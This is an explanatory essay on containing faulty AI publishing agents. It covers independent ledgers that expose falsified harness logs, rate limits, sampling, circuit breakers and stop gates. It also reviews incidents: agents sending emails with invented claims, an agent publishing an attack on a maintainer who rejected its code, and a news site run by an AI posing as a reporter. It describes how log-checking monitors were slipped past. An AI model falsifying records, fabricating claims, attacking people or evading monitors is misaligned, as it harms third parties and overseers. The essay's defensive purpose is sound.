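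### Adding a second writer

A *second writer* is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed theirs on the connection to the model and on the computer where the agent acts, both of which a harness has to use. It recorded every request and reply, every program that started and every file that changed. The harness couldn't write to this record, which the study calls a ledger.

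A program then compares the ledger with the log. Anything found only in the ledger is an omission, and anything found only in the log is an addition or a rewrite. In the 28 logs that the researchers had made aider falsify, the comparison found every false addition and every missing reply.

For their strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs from three harnesses using GPT-5.5. The program detected 64 of 66 alterations: 19 of 19 additions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It didn't flag any of the 84 clean logs as containing something false. It reported missing items in 15 of them, all of which were real gaps left by SWE-agent. To check that the rules were strict enough to flag a mismatch, the researchers compared 199 clean logs from this test and an earlier one with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the program flagged all 199.

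The earlier test, on runs with a DeepSeek model, shows how much tuning the rules may need. The comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless pattern, in which the harness recorded a final tool result that it never sent back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions, the comparison flagged only one clean log.

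They also gave a model the rules and had it try to slip a false item into each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts with new wording failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same log, and the original rules missed all of them because they checked only whether the sentence had occurred. After the first round, a one-line repair stopped the harness from reusing a genuine sentence this way, and the repaired rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

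A false log is harder to detect when the harness gives the same false information to the model and the log. The researchers modified a harness to replace failed test results with passes before the model received them. The ledger of model traffic recorded the false passes too, so it could not reveal the change on its own. The computer's own record of how each test program ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

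The extra connection added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much.

The method assumes that the operator running the ledger is honest. To check this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the strictest test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check isn't always available, since the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls for two harnesses tested later.

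All fourteen tasks involved coding, none ran longer than seven minutes, and one team operated everything. Coding also leaves unusually clear traces, since a test program either passes or fails. There seems to be no comparable experiment on publishing, so the 64 out of 66 shouldn't be treated as a forecast for a blog's log.

### Who could be the second writer for a blog

If the platform is independent of the operator, it has the best record of what the public received. If the operator owns the site, web archive copies may be the only independent record, and they are often incomplete.

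If the pipeline uses an outside model provider that stores its calls, the provider's records can show what the model wrote and which instructions and sources it received, but not whether the output was published.

A *publishing gateway* is a separate program that holds the only password to the account and sends every post to the platform. This design applies a security principle called complete mediation, which Surapani and colleagues describe as checking every attempt at the point of use. The gateway can record the requests it refuses as well as the posts the platform accepts, and it can also enforce the rate limit.

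If the operator runs the gateway, the gateway's records can expose a faulty harness but not a dishonest operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes the same point about append-only logs under the operator's control. An operator who wants outsiders to believe the records could have another company run the gateway, or at least anchor the log somewhere outside the operator's control.

### A comparison in both directions

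To check one day of the blog's log, an auditor collects every post from the blog's account, matches posts to log entries by address, and compares the hashes of the texts.

| Story | Harness log | Platform record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4820 | Published, text 3a7f | Public, text 3a7f | Match |
| 4821 | Published, text 7d02 | Public, text c418 | Texts differ |
| 4822 | No entry | Public, text 91be | Post missing from the log |
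| 4823 | Published, text e25c | No post | Log entry with no post |
| 4824 | Refused by the rate limit | No post | Match |

The log and the platform each show three publications, so a comparison of totals would find nothing wrong.

Checking each post on the platform against the log shows that story 4822 was published but not logged. The harness may have failed to record it, or a person may have posted it using the same password. If the provider's records contain the text, the model probably wrote it. If the gateway has no record of a request for it, someone must have accessed the account without going through the gateway.

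The log lists story 4823. If the post is missing from the platform, the harness may have recorded a publication that never happened, the operator may have deleted the post, or the platform may have hidden it, as Moltbook did with comments that failed its arithmetic test. The gateway's copy of the platform's reply would help, since a confirmation would mean the platform had accepted the post.

The difference in story 4821 may have arisen because someone edited the post or because the platform changed its quotation marks. The auditor should remove such formatting from both texts before hashing them, and should settle any exemptions before looking at the logs. Exemptions based on wording are risky. Dai and colleagues dropped a draft rule that ignored passages containing certain error messages, because a forger could have included one of those messages in a false entry.

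Each post should also have its own log entry. Otherwise, a single entry could account for five copies of the same article. The auditor needs to collect posts throughout the day, because a single check at midnight would miss a post that appeared at 10:00 and disappeared at noon.

### What the comparison misses

The auditor can compare records only for the accounts they know about. If an agent opens a new account and posts from it, the known account's record won't contain the post, and the harness may not log it either. The provider's records might contain the text, but someone would have to know to look for it.

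One remedy is to restrict the harness's internet access. In the strictest *Hearsay* test, the harness could reach the outside world only through the logging connection, and none of the 84 runs made a successful connection any other way. This restriction is harder to apply to a publishing agent that needs the open web for research. The operator could let the agent read any site but send posts only through the gateway. Many sites also accept posts through ordinary web requests, so the operator would have to block those too.

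Emails and private messages have no public record to compare with the log, but an auditor with access to the mail service's list of sent messages can use that instead. A recipient can confirm only the messages they received.

Neither the platform nor the model provider has a record of an editor's approval, so if the harness records a false approval for story 4812, the post, the log and the provider's records can all still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that each approval carry a digital signature tied to the specific action. The editor then acts as a second writer for that decision, provided the signing key is on the editor's own device, where the harness can't use it.

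## How limits and logs together contain a faulty run

Suppose an operator edits the blog's prompt on Monday morning, and from then on one post in five contains an invented quotation. The first bad post appears at 10:00. A reader complains on Thursday at 10:00, which ends the detection delay. The operator spends the day deciding whether the complaint is right and whether the whole pipeline is at fault, then switches off publication at 22:00. Correcting the published posts takes another week.

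The rate limit caps how many posts go out before the stop, and operators can then use the log to find the ones to correct. A token bucket with a burst of b posts and a refill of r posts a day allows at most b + r × D posts during a detection delay of D days. With a burst of 3 and a refill of 10 a day, that is 33 posts in three days. If a share p of posts is faulty, the expected number of faulty posts is at most p × (b + r × D), or 6.6 when p is 0.2. The half-day between the complaint and the stop adds up to five more posts, one of them faulty on average.

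Noticing a faulty run sooner can lower the bound as much as publishing less. With a detection delay of one day, the bound is 13 posts. To get the same bound with a three-day delay, the operator would have to cut the refill from 10 posts a day to 3.3. But nobody knows the delay in advance, and it depends largely on how many posts someone reads.

### Reading a sample

Suppose reviewers pick s of the day's r posts at random, read them, and recognise a fault with probability q. A faulty post lands in the sample with probability s/r, so the reviewers catch it with probability s × q / r. The average number of faulty posts up to and including the first one caught is the inverse of that probability:

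r / (s × q)

By the same reasoning, it takes an average of six rolls of a die to get the first six. The table assumes that reviewers read ten posts a day and recognise every fault they see (s = 10, q = 1).

| Posts a day | Share read | Average faulty posts up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 500 | 2% | 50 |

An unlucky run can publish many more faulty posts than the average. At 500 posts a day, there is about a one in twenty chance that more than 150 go out before the first is caught (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048).

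The fault rate p doesn't appear in the formula because a lower fault rate spreads the same number of faulty posts over a longer time. The first catch takes 1 / (p × s × q) days on average, which is ten days if one post in a hundred is faulty, whether the pipeline publishes 20 posts a day or 500. Reviewers read the same number of posts in those ten days either way, but at 500 a day the pipeline publishes 25 times as many. A limit therefore helps by raising the share of posts that reviewers read, not by making them notice a fault sooner.

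More faulty posts go out after a fault is caught and before the system is stopped. If stopping takes S days, the expected total is r / (s × q) + p × r × S. With one post in five faulty and half a day to stop, the total is 4 faulty posts at a limit of 20 posts a day and 100 at a limit of 500. Halving the limit halves both terms, while doubling the number of posts that reviewers read halves only the first.

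### Where the arithmetic fails

The sampling formula assumes that faults are independent, that the pipeline publishes at a constant rate and that every faulty post does equal harm.

Faults from one bad prompt are often similar, so a reviewer who misses one may miss them all. Suppose reviewers always recognise invented quotations but never recognise wrong dates. If the two faults are equally likely, q is 0.5 on average, and the formula gives 4 faulty posts at 20 posts a day. But the reviewers would catch a run of invented quotations after 2 posts on average and would never catch a run of wrong dates.

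A constant rate is also unrealistic for a pipeline that publishes everything at 03:00, because the whole day's batch is public before anyone reads a post. The bound b + r × D still holds, since it doesn't depend on who reads which posts.

The most serious problem is that some faulty posts do more harm than others. The formula counts faulty posts up to the first one caught, which is already public by then. Suppose one post in 10,000 falsely accuses a private person of a crime. A pipeline that publishes 500 posts a day produces such a post every 20 days on average, and one that publishes 20 a day produces one every 500 days. The limit makes these posts rarer but no less harmful, and only a check before publication, not sampling, could prevent the first one.

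### How often people and programs recognise a fault

The best recent evidence on q comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

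If q were 0.136 for a blog's reviewers, the average number of faulty posts up to the first catch would rise from 2 to 15 at 20 posts a day, and from 50 to 368 at 500 a day. Someone whose job is to read articles would probably do better than a programmer approving commands in the middle of other work. But the testers got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If article reviewers tire in the same way, doubling the number of posts they read won't double the number of faults they catch.

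In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. An editor with half an hour a week might therefore do more good reviewing the list of planned subjects than clicking through finished posts, although a higher rejection rate doesn't prove better judgment.

An automatic monitor can read every post without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked. If the monitor reads every post and q is 0.89, the formula gives 1.1 faulty posts up to and including the first one caught. A monitor that works before publication can also keep that one from being published.

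A monitor for articles would probably do worse than those figures. It could recognize a command that deletes a database as dangerous from the text alone, but it has to check an invented quotation against a source because the quotation looks real. Attackers can also search for a monitor's weak spots. When the safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in recorded coding sessions, Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Such a monitor is a content filter, and the rate limit still caps how much can get past it.

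### Circuit breakers

An alert can warn of a possible fault, but the person who receives it may be asleep. A *circuit breaker* stops publication once a warning condition holds, without waiting for a person to decide.

Bulk email services have used circuit breakers for years. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, may pause a customer's sending when 10% of the emails bounce or 0.5% draw complaints, partly to protect other customers who share the same sending addresses. When AWS puts an account under review, it gives the customer time to fix the problem before pausing sending. AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending* explains how customers can act sooner by building an automatic pause with their own thresholds.

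Bounces and complaints are convenient signals because the sender doesn't have to judge the content. But they are noisy at low volume. One complaint in 100 emails is a rate of 1%, twice the threshold, so a small sender's own breaker should also require a minimum number of complaints. A blog post can't bounce, and readers who believe an invented quotation don't complain about it.

In designs for AI agents, the agent's behaviour triggers the stop. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a circuit breaker for agents that manage computer systems. It opens, and a person takes over, after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals under the system's rules, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes freezing an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task. The freeze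 preserves the agent's memory so that people can inspect it.

*AgentCity* would also freeze an agent whose reasoning strays more than two standard deviations from its assigned task. If the deviations follow a bell curve, which the proposal requires its users to verify, about 2.28% of normal readings would exceed that threshold. A monitor that checked 500 posts a day would raise about 11 false alarms daily, and the operator would probably switch it off within a week.

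Requiring several flags in a row reduces false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 89% of faulty posts and 2.28% of sound ones, independently, and the breaker opens after three flags in a row.

| Share of posts that are faulty | Average posts until the breaker opens |
|---|---|
| None | About 86,000 |
| One in ten | About 850 |
| Half | About 18 |
| All | About 4 |

This breaker works very well against a total failure but poorly against scattered faults, which a second rule can catch by counting flags over a longer period. Claude Code uses both types of rule. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve each action. An unattended pipeline has no user to ask, so its breaker should stop publication until someone is available.

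### Making a stop take effect

A stop command may not stop every action in a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In each, at least one configuration let an action finish after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

Approval gates had a similar gap. In all five frameworks that have them, while one action awaited approval, another from the same step could go ahead. For example, an email announcing a post could be sent while an editor was still reviewing the post. When Khan ran live models on tasks written to create this situation, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap rarely mattered.

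A tool can't take back an action that has passed its *commit point*. An email passes that point when the harness hands it over for delivery. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass through and that refuses late requests from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. Like the publishing gateway, it works only if the agent can't bypass it.

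An operator who can't tell which runs are still active can revoke the credential those runs use. This also stops any properly working pipeline that shares the credential, so each pipeline should have its own. Revocation won't stop posts that the platform has already accepted and scheduled, and on some services an open login session stays valid after the password is changed. Revocation can also leave the operator unable to delete the bad posts, unless there is a separate credential for deletions and corrections that the agent never holds.

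### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, did not enforce its limits in software, and nobody read its warnings. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how the firm's order router turned 212 customer orders into millions on August 1, 2012. The router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In about 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

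A technician had copied new software to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The old code used to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and didn't retest the code.

The first warnings came at 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30. An internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled", which named the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

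Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. But it hadn't connected that limit to any control that could block orders, and the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. The main monitoring tool relied on a person watching it. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person had to know the limits already.

Knight also had no procedure for responding to such an incident. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began making the same mistake as the eighth. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

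An enforced limit on the account would have stopped the router early, even if no one understood the fault. A limit would do the same for a publishing pipeline, but a pipeline's errors are harder to detect. Knight's error was simple to check for, because the shares the router bought should have matched the shares customers ordered. A pipeline can check that each job produces one post, but no such count shows whether the post is true. Knight could also sell the unwanted shares, though at a terrible price, while a publisher can't undo a false accusation. Most of the loss fell on Knight itself, which gave the firm a reason to stop that a content farm's operator may lack.

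### Finding the faulty step

Once publication has stopped, the operator can use the log to look for the cause. Researchers test this by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking it to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

It is hard to find the exact step that caused a run to fail. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. When a model read the whole log and named a step, it was right in 15–18% of cases. The paper's own method, which maps which steps used the results of earlier ones and then traces the failure back through that map, found the exact step in up to 52.7% of cases. The simple method was much better at getting close, with 61–73% of its answers within three steps of the error, so an operator using it should also read the steps on either side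 of the one it names.

Faulty steps are easier to find when logs record what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with logs of this kind. A model that could search the logs found the exact step where the failure began in 30.3% of cases, and in 33.3% when it could also rerun parts of the task. Without the agents' inputs, accuracy fell to 19%. The model had the correct answer to each task in these tests, and without it, accuracy on the full logs was 26.1%. Experts also disagreed about where the failures began. Their agreement on the step before they discussed the cases was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

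Some results look much better, but mostly on errors that researchers planted. With their full records, Shah and Kathrotia traced 98.3% of 120 planted faults to the exact step, compared with 10.8–16.7% with more ordinary logs. When they removed the information about where each piece of text came from, accuracy dropped to 48.3%. Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3% on Who&When Pro, another collection of planted errors.

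Planted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined the two systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. A simple word-based classifier that looked at the reasoning in each step separately found 95–100% of the planted errors. On one of those systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found only 56–59%. In a different collection, the word-based approach found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reran a published method with a small model and found that it didn't reliably beat even a rule based only on a step's position.

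People can also miss errors when they review logs. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a technology firm whether a web-browsing agent's answers were right. They recognised 39–65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen summarised the agent's work. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. In a follow-up study, also with twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but not noticeably more often, and they were more confident when they missed one.

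*From Watching to Steering* (2026) had a more encouraging result. Its 20 participants answered questions about a coding agent's runs with 76% accuracy using ordinary logs. With a visual display, they reached 95% in less than half the time. The questions tested whether people could understand the record and find things in it, which is easier than judging whether the agent's answer was true. None of these logs had been falsified, either, and readers miss many careful alterations.

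Containing a faulty run requires much less information than diagnosing it. If each log entry records the prompt version and the post's address, the operator can find the posts that may be faulty by looking up every post that used Monday's prompt. The search for the decisive error can wait until the pipeline has stopped.

### Withdrawing what is already public

Stopping the pipeline doesn't remove the posts it has already published. In the Monday-to-Thursday example, the log could list up to 38 of them (3 + 10 × 3.5), which would take about three and a half hours to read. A pipeline that publishes 500 posts a day would leave 1,750 to check, which would take more than 160 hours. A lower limit therefore also makes correction more practical. The operator of the larger pipeline might have to take down all 1,750 posts first and restore the sound ones later. If one in five is faulty, that would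 temporarily remove 1,400 good posts.

If the log records the recipients of each email, the operator can also use it to reach people who received a faulty item. No one can unsend those emails, so a correction has to go out as a new message. An ordinary rate limit could delay corrections, because they will wait in the same queue as new articles if the gateway allows one edit per run or a breaker blocks every request. Corrections should have their own allowance, and a person should approve them, since a faulty agent could otherwise use that allowance to rewrite posts that had no errors.

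Deleting a post removes only the copy that the operator controls. Search engines may keep showing an extract for a while, and web archives, screenshots and sites that republish articles can preserve the text indefinitely. The log can't list these copies because the pipeline didn't make them. If the original address returns an error page, a reader who follows a link there from a copy won't learn that the claim was false. For most mistakes, a correction notice at that address is more useful. If the post falsely accused a private person, the notice should avoid repeating the accusation.

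If the gateway holds each post for an hour before publishing it, the operator can cancel every post still waiting when a monitor raises an alarm, before any copies exist. The hold is useless if nothing checks the posts during that hour, because a fault that only readers notice will surface after publication.

### Raising the limit after a clean record

After repairing the fault, the operator has to decide how fast the pipeline may publish again. They can vary the controls by the risk of each action. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, agents can read live systems freely, but they need approval to make changes and are forbidden to delete anything. A blog could similarly publish weather reports automatically but hold any post that names a private person.

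Another approach is to start with a low limit and raise it as the pipeline builds up a clean record. A short clean record is weak evidence of a low fault rate. If a share p of posts is faulty, the chance that n posts in a row are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the fault rate, which is close to 3/n for more than about twenty posts.

| Posts checked, no faults | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Time at 10 posts a day |
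|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Half a day |
| 21 | 13% | 2 days |
| 100 | 3% | 10 days |
| 300 | 1% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 days |

Frase's threshold of five approvals therefore can't rule out a pipeline that gets almost half its posts wrong. Small samples cause the same problem in research. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a program that flags errors in agents' runs. The program raised no false alarms on 21 clean cases, but its actual false-alarm rate could still have been about 13%.

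The operator could use the 3/n rule to decide how quickly to raise a limit. If the operator will accept at most m faulty posts a day, the limit after n clean checks should be no more than m × n / 3 posts a day. With m = 1, the pipeline may publish 10 posts a day after 30 clean checks and 100 after 300. The operator should lower the limit after even one confirmed fault.

Only checked posts count towards n, and reviewers miss some faults. If they recognise a fault with probability q, the bound becomes roughly 3 / (n × q). At the 13.6% from Anthropic's test, 100 posts without a detected fault would still allow a fault rate of about 22%. The record also applies only to the pipeline that produced those posts. An operator who switches to a new model or rewrites the prompt, as on that Monday morning, has to start counting again from n = 0.

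## What three incidents show about limits and logs

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, outsiders worked out in some detail how an AI system came to send or publish things that upset people. The first system emailed strangers, the second attacked a programmer on its blog, and the third ran a news site with an invented reporter. All three worked at a modest pace, so an ordinary daily cap would have changed very little.

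### AI Village's emails to strangers

AI Village is a public experiment that Sage, a non-profit, began in April 2025. It gives each agent a computer and an email account, puts the agents in a group chat, and sets them a new open-ended goal every few weeks. The project's website lets anyone replay what the agents did.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in autumn 2025 when four agents running versions of Anthropic's Claude tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. The article originally reported the 300 emails as sent, but now reports them as attempted.

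Some of the emails promoted a benefits eligibility tool that the agents had built when their goal was to reduce global poverty. Only one NGO, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately, and both declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

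Opus's saved memory contained both Sonnet's claim and an accurate note of the rejection. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' recorded reasoning. A reader of the logs can therefore follow how the false claim spread, but can't tell why Opus wrote the false version with both notes in its prompt.

The 300 emails averaged about five per agent per day over two weeks, and a daily cap of ten per agent would have allowed 560. A cap on the whole campaign might have done more, because the emails got less accurate as the agents went on. When the agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists, most of them started making things up after about five to ten emails. A total limit of five emails per agent would have ended that campaign at 20, mostly before the fabrication began. It wouldn't have stopped Sonnet 4.5 from claiming early on that it had followed one journalist's channel "for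 years".

The invented addresses were a much better warning sign. If "a few dozen" means 36, 88% of the agents' emails failed, far above the 10% bounce rate at which AWS may pause a customer's sending. If those emails bounced, a circuit breaker set to open after ten failures would have stopped all four agents after about 11 emails.

That breaker would not have helped at Christmas, because by then an agent had learned to find real addresses. The goal for December 25 was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank well-known programmers. It reported emailing Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike within half an hour. Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, responded furiously on the social network Bluesky.

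In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence by the next day. The project's replay page loads its transcripts into the visitor's browser, so Willison saved everything the page loaded and searched the files for Pike's name. A coding agent then put the relevant entries in order.

| Time on December 25 (UTC) | State of the email to Pike |
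|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | Address entered. The agent had found it by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub |
| 18:39:29 | Subject entered |
| 18:42:26 | Body entered, nothing sent |
| 18:43:34 | Sent. The number of messages in the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 |

These entries are the agent's own progress reports, which would be weak evidence by themselves. One of them gives Christmas as day 268 of the project, while the replay page numbers it 265. But Pike's copy of the email is a separate record of this one message. It shows an arrival time of 5:43 AM, which matches 18:43 UTC in a time zone eleven hours ahead, such as Sydney's in December.

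Willison could explain the email so quickly because the log was detailed and public. The log had also been public during the autumn emails, and Tekofsky's article about those came out on November 21, more than a month before Pike heard from the agent. The project already knew that its agents were writing to strangers, but nobody had decided that this was a fault to fix.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the agents hadn't been emailing many people until recently. The project had now told them not to send unsolicited email, both in their prompt and in a direct message. He conceded that it probably should have done this when the agents first emailed organisations about poverty. He also thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking quotes a further defence,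 that there is value in observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

Willison argued mainly that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and no person had made that decision. His objection applies even to an accurate thank-you note that is properly logged and well under any daily cap.

Willison's first thought was that the project could have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of relying on a prompt. He then realised that the agents would still need some instruction, because an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. Disabling the project's accounts would have stopped the email to Pike, which went through one of them, and the instruction might discourage an agent from looking for another route.

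The project's agents are meant to run shops and organise events, so a complete block would defeat its purpose. A narrower rule could let agents reply to anyone who had written to them but hold every first message to a stranger until a person approved it. The number of agents also matters, because a cap per agent would now permit nearly seven times as many emails as it would have at the start. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the project has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight.

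### MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because matplotlib requires every submission to involve a person who understands the new code. The agent researched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is Shambaugh's own account of the incident.

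The attack was detected almost immediately. The agent posted a link to it in the discussion of its rejected code, and Shambaugh was drafting a public response the same day. Even so, The Shamblog reports that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with invented quotations from Shambaugh, and later admitted that AI had generated them. Nobody could have found these errors from a log of the agent's posts.

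Nobody knew who ran the agent, so Shambaugh looked for evidence in its public activity on GitHub. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the data. The Shamblog reports 59 hours of continuous activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period.

People need sleep, so the pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work. It doesn't establish who chose the target, because an operator can message an agent at any hour and those messages don't pass through GitHub. Sorting the activity by time of day didn't help locate the operator either, because much of it was a response to other people and probably reflected when those people were awake.

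The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and wrote that they had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

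The operator had also told the agent to blog often so that they could follow its work. This made the public blog their main way of monitoring the agent, so they could not read a bad post before the public could.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the complaints, the operator told it to act more professionally. But the published denial includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not". The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, which suggests the operator controlled it but doesn't verify anything else they wrote.

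The operator also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when right, to champion free speech, and not to be an "asshole". Its last line was an invitation for the agent to edit the file as it learned. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, or whether the agent had changed them.

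Shambaugh weighed three explanations in The Shamblog. The odds in the table are his, and the last column lists the records that would probably have shown which explanation was correct.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Useful missing records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without an order | 75% | The operator's messages, and every version of SOUL.md with its date and author |
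| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator's messages |
| A person wrote the attack or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | The harness's record of model and tool calls |

The history of SOUL.md matters most to the first explanation, which covers two different failures. If the operator wrote the combative lines, they set up an aggressive agent and didn't watch it. If the agent added the lines over many sessions, its instructions drifted without anyone choosing the result. Shambaugh found signs of both. Mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God" look human, while other lines read like a model's writing. Saving a copy of the file whenever it changed would have taken almost no effort, but the log would also need to record who made each change.

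Anyone relying on a log that the operator produced afterwards would still have to trust the operator. The model providers might have had independent evidence. The agent had to reread SOUL.md in each session, so any provider that stored the agent's requests may have held dated copies of the file. The operator had switched between providers, so any copies would be spread among several companies.

Even a cap of one post a day would have let the attack through, and it could have delayed the agent's apology, which came within the same 59 hours. Reading a sample of posts after publication would have been too late for Shambaugh. A hold on any post that names a private person is the control most likely to have helped. But it depends on the reviewer, and an operator who told the agent to stop asking might have approved the post without reading it.

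The operator could still have limited the aftermath. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the post stayed up after the apology. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place. Deleting the account would have removed the attack from GitHub, along with much of the independent record of it.

### The news site with an AI reporter

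The Wire by Acutus, a news site, appeared on December 29, 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months. In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the article's full title in advance and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent.

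Chen had been contacting people for months. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email Chen sent the campaign group in February. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, had given comments to the site and publicly described it as the work of independent journalists. Nobody has reported how many people received such emails.

An AI detector classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and 28% as partly AI-generated. The site itself provided better evidence. The code that every visitor's browser downloaded included parts of the private editing dashboard. A public web address also returned the full database of stories, with records of how the system had reviewed each one. The site's operators had apparently published this audit log by accident.

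Johnston inferred from the code and database how the site probably operated. Someone entered a topic and some background for the AI, then pressed a button marked "Generate Story Draft". Other fields referred to a "reporter agent" that submitted interviews and an "AI interviewer" that used suggested questions. An AI reviewer then checked the draft in five categories, including quote accuracy and source verification. It flagged problems and proposed corrections, which a person presumably accepted or rejected before clicking to publish.

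Some later coverage described the human role differently. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* calls the pipeline "fully automated". Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, reports that a human carried out one of the five review steps. Johnston's evidence suggests that a person was involved in starting, correcting and publishing articles but spent very little time on them.

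The median time between the first resolved problem and the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. At an average reading speed, 54 seconds is enough to read about 214 words. The timestamps don't cover the time before the first problem was resolved, so the person could have read the article then. But the automatic reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was "needs_revision", and the review step didn't stop any of the 42 from being published.

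### Who was answerable for the site

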